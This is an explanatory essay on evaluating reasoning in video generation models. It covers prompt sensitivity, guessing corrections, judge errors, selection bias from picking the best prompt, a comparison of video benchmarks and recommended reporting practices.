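The same task can be set in many ways. A maze can be a black-and-white grid, a video game or a flat seen from above, and the prompt can ask for a line, a moving object or a glowing path. A model that fails with one combination may succeed with another. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore separate performance, which is what a model does in a particular test, from competence, which is its underlying ability. The distinction comes from linguistics, where a tired speaker may garble a sentence and still know the grammar. Wiedemer and colleagues cite the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who applied it to comparisons between people and machines in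 *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

Let s(p) be the long-run success rate with prompt p. If ability means the highest rate that any fair prompt could reach, then

s(p) ≤ max s(q), taken over all fair prompts q.

This is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether the measured score is close to s(p) and on which prompts count as fair. A prompt that lists every turn in a maze could raise the maximum score, but that score would not be evidence of whether the model can find the route itself.

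Wiedemer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to tasks that Veo 3 failed, such as folding laundry or planning how to get a sofa through a small door. This is a reasonable warning about relying on a single prompt. But taken too far, it would make any claim of ability impossible to disprove, because someone could always try another prompt.

A failure is more informative when more prompts have been tried. If 20 independently written prompts all fail, the share of similar prompts that would work is probably below 14% (the one-sided 95% limit). Prompts of a different kind may still work. On number sorting, for example, a new answer event raised Veo 3.1's success rate from 4% to 86%.

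### When a success does not show ability

Wiedemer and colleagues use the rule that any success rate above zero suggests a model has the ability being tested. This rule holds only if the model would be unlikely to succeed without that ability.

On the researchers' visual analogy test, a model that drew nothing would still score about 33% by chance. The starting image shows an object before and after a change, plus a second object, and Veo has to draw the second object after the same change. Gemini 2.5 Pro then picks which of three candidate pictures is most similar to Veo's drawing. If Veo drew nothing, or the wrong type of object, the researchers chose a candidate at random.

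Veo 3 completed analogies involving colour and size, but it scored below 33% on reflections and rotations. It tended to reflect or rotate the object along the wrong axis, and taking a majority vote over more attempts lowered its score. The researchers conclude that the model has a systematic bias. On a test like this, a score of 25% would be evidence of a consistent mistake, even though it is well above zero.

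A simple correction for guessing is possible when the chance rate g is known. If a model truly solves a share a of the problems and guesses at random on the rest, then

score = a + (1 − a)g, so a = (score − g) / (1 − g).

On the bucket test, where g is one third, the correction lowers Veo 3.1's score from 41.3% to about 12% on sketches and from 59.3% to about 39% on realistic scenes. It assumes that every failure to solve the problem leads to a random guess, but the results on reflections show that this is not always true.

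Lenient scoring can have a larger effect than chance. In one of the 62 short tests, a person has to get a walnut out of an aquarium. Veo 3 showed the person retrieving it with a tool in 11 of 12 videos, but in only one without the tool passing through the glass. Wiedemer and colleagues publish both rates, 92% and 8%. The 92% rate suggests that Veo 3 can choose a suitable tool, but the 8% rate better measures whether it can show a physically possible way to use one.

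Automatic judges can also count failed videos as successes. If a judge does this for 5% of failed videos, a model that never solves the task will score about 5%. The same error rate could account for most of a score of 8%, though it would hardly affect a score of 60%.

Finally, the answer may come from a part of the system other than the video model, as it probably did when Veo 3 solved a sudoku in 67% of videos. Some newer methods deliberately use a vision-language model to interpret the task and rewrite the prompt. *VLMs are Good Teachers for Video Reasoning via Adaptive Test-Time Optimization* (2026) calls this approach "VLM-as-Solver". One such method, VideoTPO from *TiViBench*, also revises the prompt again based on the generated videos. A high score with such a method is a lower bound on the ability of the combined system, but not of the video model alone.

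### Published criticism

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) published the best-known criticism, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, a month after the original paper. They tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning, from following paths to reading medical scans. They found promising results on short, simple tasks but concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own.

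This conclusion is compatible with most of what Wiedemer and colleagues found. A model that solves a task 20% of the time can solve it, but not reliably. The two groups disagree more about which of these facts to emphasize than about the findings themselves.

The criticism is based on tests with only one prompt per case, so the results don't show how much the choice of prompt mattered. Experts wrote the prompts in a fixed style, with a static camera, explicit constraints and no hints at the answer. Guo and colleagues state that this style ensures that differences in output mainly reflect the model's reasoning and not the prompt. But scores can vary widely even between prompts in a similar style. Prompts 2 and 8 of the symmetry test are both direct instructions with a static camera, and on random patterns they scored 65% and 9%.

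Each prompt also produced only six videos. If none of the six succeeds, the long-run success rate could still be as high as 46% (the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval).

Some of the prompts also test something other than the original question. One problem in the supplement to *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* requires choosing the moves that take an arrow from its start to its end position. The video prompt includes the correct answer, one unit forward and then one unit left, despite the rule against hints. Veo 3 still failed, which is evidence of trouble following or drawing the moves rather than finding them. A geometry problem originally required the area of a shape, but its video prompt requires only a line between two labelled points. Veo 3 succeeded in five of six videos without having to calculate the area.

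*ViGoR-Bench* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Illusion of Reasoning" in video models, whose videos look coherent but rarely reach the right answer. The benchmark scores the process and the final result separately.

| Veo 3 on ViGoR-Bench | Process (0 to 100 for the whole video) | Result (share of final frames that pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Background preserved | 69.0 | 33.6 |
| Visual quality | 85.3 | 25.0 |
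| Reasoning | 31.9 | 8.4 |
| Average, including a score for following rules | 55.8 | 20.5 |

The drop from 55.8 to 20.5 is weaker evidence for an illusion than it looks, because the two columns use different scales. A mostly correct video gets partial credit for its process but none for its result. Visual quality drops even more than reasoning does, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the stricter scoring. Veo's tendency to change a scene after finishing the task may also lower the result scores, which depend on the final frame. The 8.4% is more informative than the gap because it shows that Veo 3 rarely ended with the right answer under these prompts and default settings.

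Wiedemer and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to either paper, but Geirhos and colleagues, from the same laboratory, give a partial answer by arguing that tests on sketches underestimate video models.

That answer does not remove the doubts about reliability. In VGI-Bench, which uses realistic pictures, He and colleagues report a main score and a strict success rate, which counts only complete solutions that break no rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, had a strict success rate of 14.0%, compared with a main score of 51.0. Veo 3.1 had a strict success rate of 5.3%.

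People reached 97.1% on the same benchmark, but their task was easier. They could draw a route on the picture or explain their solution aloud, while the models had to produce a whole video without a mistake. Firestone warns against this kind of unequal comparison. The strict rate may also be too low, because a single false alarm from the automatic judge fails a correct video.

Most headline scores overstate how reliable a model is for an ordinary user, who writes one prompt, probably makes one or two videos and has no answer key for picking the best one. *V-ReasonBench* reports pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. Sora 2 scored 72% by this measure on structured problems such as arithmetic and sudoku. Its success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 22% to 72%, depending on how much the problems differ in difficulty.

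### The best of twenty equal prompts

Choosing the prompt with the highest score creates a selection effect, even if the scorer is perfect and no answer leaks. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts that all have a true success rate of 30%, with 50 independent videos for each. The standard deviation of each measured score is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the top-scoring prompt will appear to succeed about 42% of the time. The researcher would report a 12-point gain over a typical prompt, but the gain would be due entirely to chance.

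An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for choosing the prompt with the best score, because the usual formula assumes that the prompt was chosen without looking at the scores. The 95% interval around the best score would lie entirely above 30% about 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for a prompt chosen in advance.

Using the same few pictures for many videos makes the problem worse. A prompt may suit one picture by accident, for instance because its wording fits that layout, and ten videos of the picture then repeat the same piece of luck. If m is the number of videos per picture and ρ is the correlation between videos of the same picture, the variance grows by a factor of

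1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five pictures, ten videos of each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 50 videos give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The table shows the average score of the best prompt when every prompt has a true rate of 30%.

| Prompts tried | 200 independent videos each | 50 independent videos each | 50 videos each, from five pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
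| 5 | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 47% |
| 20 | 36% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 38% | 46% | 57% |

The last column applies to luck specific to one combination of prompt and picture. A picture that is easy under every prompt raises all the scores, which makes the whole test too easy but does not favour any prompt.

These figures apply when the prompts are equally good. If some are better than others, the top-scoring prompt is usually one of the better ones, and less of its lead comes from luck.

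### Choosing on one set of pictures and reporting on another

Researchers can remove the bias by splitting the pictures into two sets. They compare all the prompts on the first set, choose one, and use it to make new videos for the second set. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the score on the second set would average 30%, as it should.

Generating new videos from the same pictures removes the luck that comes from the random noise in each video. But a prompt that happens to suit five particular mazes will still suit them on the second try, so the pictures have to be new as well. Geirhos and colleagues estimate a cost of $3.20 per video, so testing the best sorting prompt on 50 new sets of numbers, with one video each, would cost $160.

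If there are too few pictures for separate sets to choose the prompt and test it, researchers can divide them into five groups. They choose the prompt on four groups and test it on the fifth, repeating until each group has been used for testing once. The average of the five test scores measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of prompt. If the chosen prompt differs between rounds, that is a sign that the best one is uncertain.

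Choosing between prompts is also legitimate when the method does not use the correct answers. If a vision-language model picks the video that seems best from several, a user could do the same, so the choice is part of the system. Bias arises when researchers use the scores to choose which result to report. In an extreme case, Geirhos and colleagues produced one of their results by picking the best of 20 redrawn pictures separately for every problem. They label this result an oracle, meaning that it depends on knowing which videos were correct.

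It is hard to tell how much selection affected the results of Wiedemer and colleagues. Their main symmetry test used prompt 2, which had the second-highest scores, so they did not simply report the highest-scoring prompt. But the main test used the same kinds of pictures as the test that compared prompts, and the paper does not state how many prompts the researchers tried for the other six measured tasks. They probably tried quite a few, since the paper also recommends wordings found in "other experiments".

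The choice of tasks can also limit what a score supports. He and colleagues kept only tasks that some models solved and others failed, so VGI-Bench scores measure performance on tasks near the limit of models such as Sora 2, Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, rather than on visual tasks in general.

### Lessons from language models

Language model researchers met the same problem earlier. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details, such as spacing, capitalization and the separators between fields. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often did not for another. The researchers recommend reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

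In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks, using many paraphrases of each instruction. Different paraphrases changed both the scores and the ranking of the models. The researchers suggest summarizing the scores according to how they will be used. Someone building a product around one task can search for a good prompt and needs the maximum score, while someone who wants to know how a model performs across many users' wordings needs the average.

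The average is also a reason to spend money on more wordings before more videos. If the true success rates of plausible prompts have a standard deviation of σ, and a researcher tests P randomly chosen prompts with N videos in total, the standard error of the average is roughly

√(σ²/P + s(1 − s)/N),

where s is the average success rate. On random symmetry patterns, the ten prompts suggest a σ of about 23 points after subtracting sampling noise. With 250 videos of a single prompt, the standard error would be about 23 points, and further videos would hardly reduce it. The same 250 videos spread over ten prompts would bring it down to about 8. The formula ignores differences between pictures, and it treats the ten prompts as a random sample of what people might write, which they were not.

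Researchers can evaluate many prompts without running the full test on each one. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran each prompt on a small part of a test and used a statistical model to estimate the remaining results. This let them estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The method might be particularly useful for video models because each video takes so much computation to generate, but nobody appears to have tried it on them.

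More recent studies differ on how large the problem still is. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two strong models at the time, remained sensitive to rewordings that kept the meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. Rigid answer matching marks a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it unexpectedly, and some prompts lead to such phrasing more often than others. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and rankings were more stable.

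This could well happen with video too, since a judge can miss some answer events more easily than others. But scoring is unlikely to explain the symmetry results, because the average number of wrong cells also ranged from 3.5 to 21 on random patterns. The remedy is also less promising for video. *V-ReasonBench* avoids vision-language judges for some grid-based tasks, including symmetry, because they often misread small cells and thin lines.

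### When underestimating a model is the greater danger

In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because a poorly prompted model may look safe and someone else may later find a prompt that works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore advises testers in its *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) to look for failures that a modest effort could fix, and to leave a safety margin for improvements they did not find. Searching for the best prompt is the right approach for this purpose, but the resulting score should not be presented as typical when comparing models.

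### What current video benchmarks do

The table compares five benchmarks. VBVR-Bench, the test in *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), has 100 tasks. A dash means the detail is unclear.

| Benchmark | Wordings per task image | Videos per prompt | Prompt rewriting | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-CoF (Guo and colleagues) | One, in a fixed style | 6 | Not mentioned in the set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 16 frames |
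| ViGoR-Bench | One | – | Default settings, no mention of rewriting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the correct answer |
| VBVR-Bench | – | – | – | Programs with fixed rules |
| V-ReasonBench | One, identical for all models | 5 | Default settings, no mention of rewriting | Programs for seven tasks, a vision-language model for six |
| VGI-Bench | One, plus oracle prompts for seven tasks | Apparently 1 | Considered in the oracle-prompt test | Gemini 3 Flash |

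VGI-Bench probably used one video per task image, because its groups contain 25 or 35 images and nearly all its strict success rates are multiples of 1/25 or 1/35.

None of these benchmarks, except possibly VBVR-Bench, tests several ordinary wordings of the same problem. Their scores therefore depend, to an unknown extent, on luck in the choice of prompt. Generating more videos per prompt, as in *V-ReasonBench*, does not reduce this effect.

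"Default settings" is also an incomplete description, because it leaves out whether a rewriter changed the prompts. Wan 2.5's rewriter raised its score on *V-ReasonBench* by about 10 points, enough to change its place in a ranking. *TiViBench* gives more detail for two open models, stating that neither Wan 2.1 nor HunyuanVideo has a built-in rewriter.

The scorers also differ in how often they agree with people. *V-ReasonBench* reports 97% agreement on pass or fail decisions. Han and colleagues report 79% agreement for their result scores and 73% for their process scores, even though their judge had the correct answers. Without those answers, agreement fell to 71% and 68%.

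VBVR-Bench uses tasks with a single correct answer that a program can check, so it doesn't need a judging model. Its designers also chose simple scenes with little texture so that drawing problems would interfere less with reasoning. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully separate drawing from reasoning. Video models tend to make more drawing errors in abstract scenes, so the simple scenes may add some of the interference they were meant to reduce.

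### What to report

The ten-prompt symmetry study is a good starting point for a reporting standard because Wiedemer and colleagues print every prompt with its score. A full report of a prompt-dependent result would include the following.

- All the prompts that the researchers tried, including those they gave up on early, and the rewritten versions if the service returns them. If they could not turn off or read a rewriter, the report should mention it.
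- The lowest, median and highest scores. On random symmetry patterns, the best prompt scored 68% and the median was only 16%. The median depends on which prompts are in the list, so it means little unless readers can see them.
- The rule for choosing the main prompt, the number of pictures and videos behind the choice, and whether the final score comes from new pictures. A prompt that the researchers fixed before seeing any results needs no correction.
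- Confidence intervals that allow for repeated use of the same pictures. One way is to draw whole pictures at random, with replacement and with all their videos, and recalculate the score several thousand times. This works poorly with only five or six pictures, and no formula can make up for pictures that nobody tested.
- How the scorer works, including the number of attempts and whether it uses the best or the last frame. Its error rates should be separate for each prompt, with wrongly passed and wrongly failed videos counted apart, because a judge that is stricter with one answer event can make an equally good prompt look worse.
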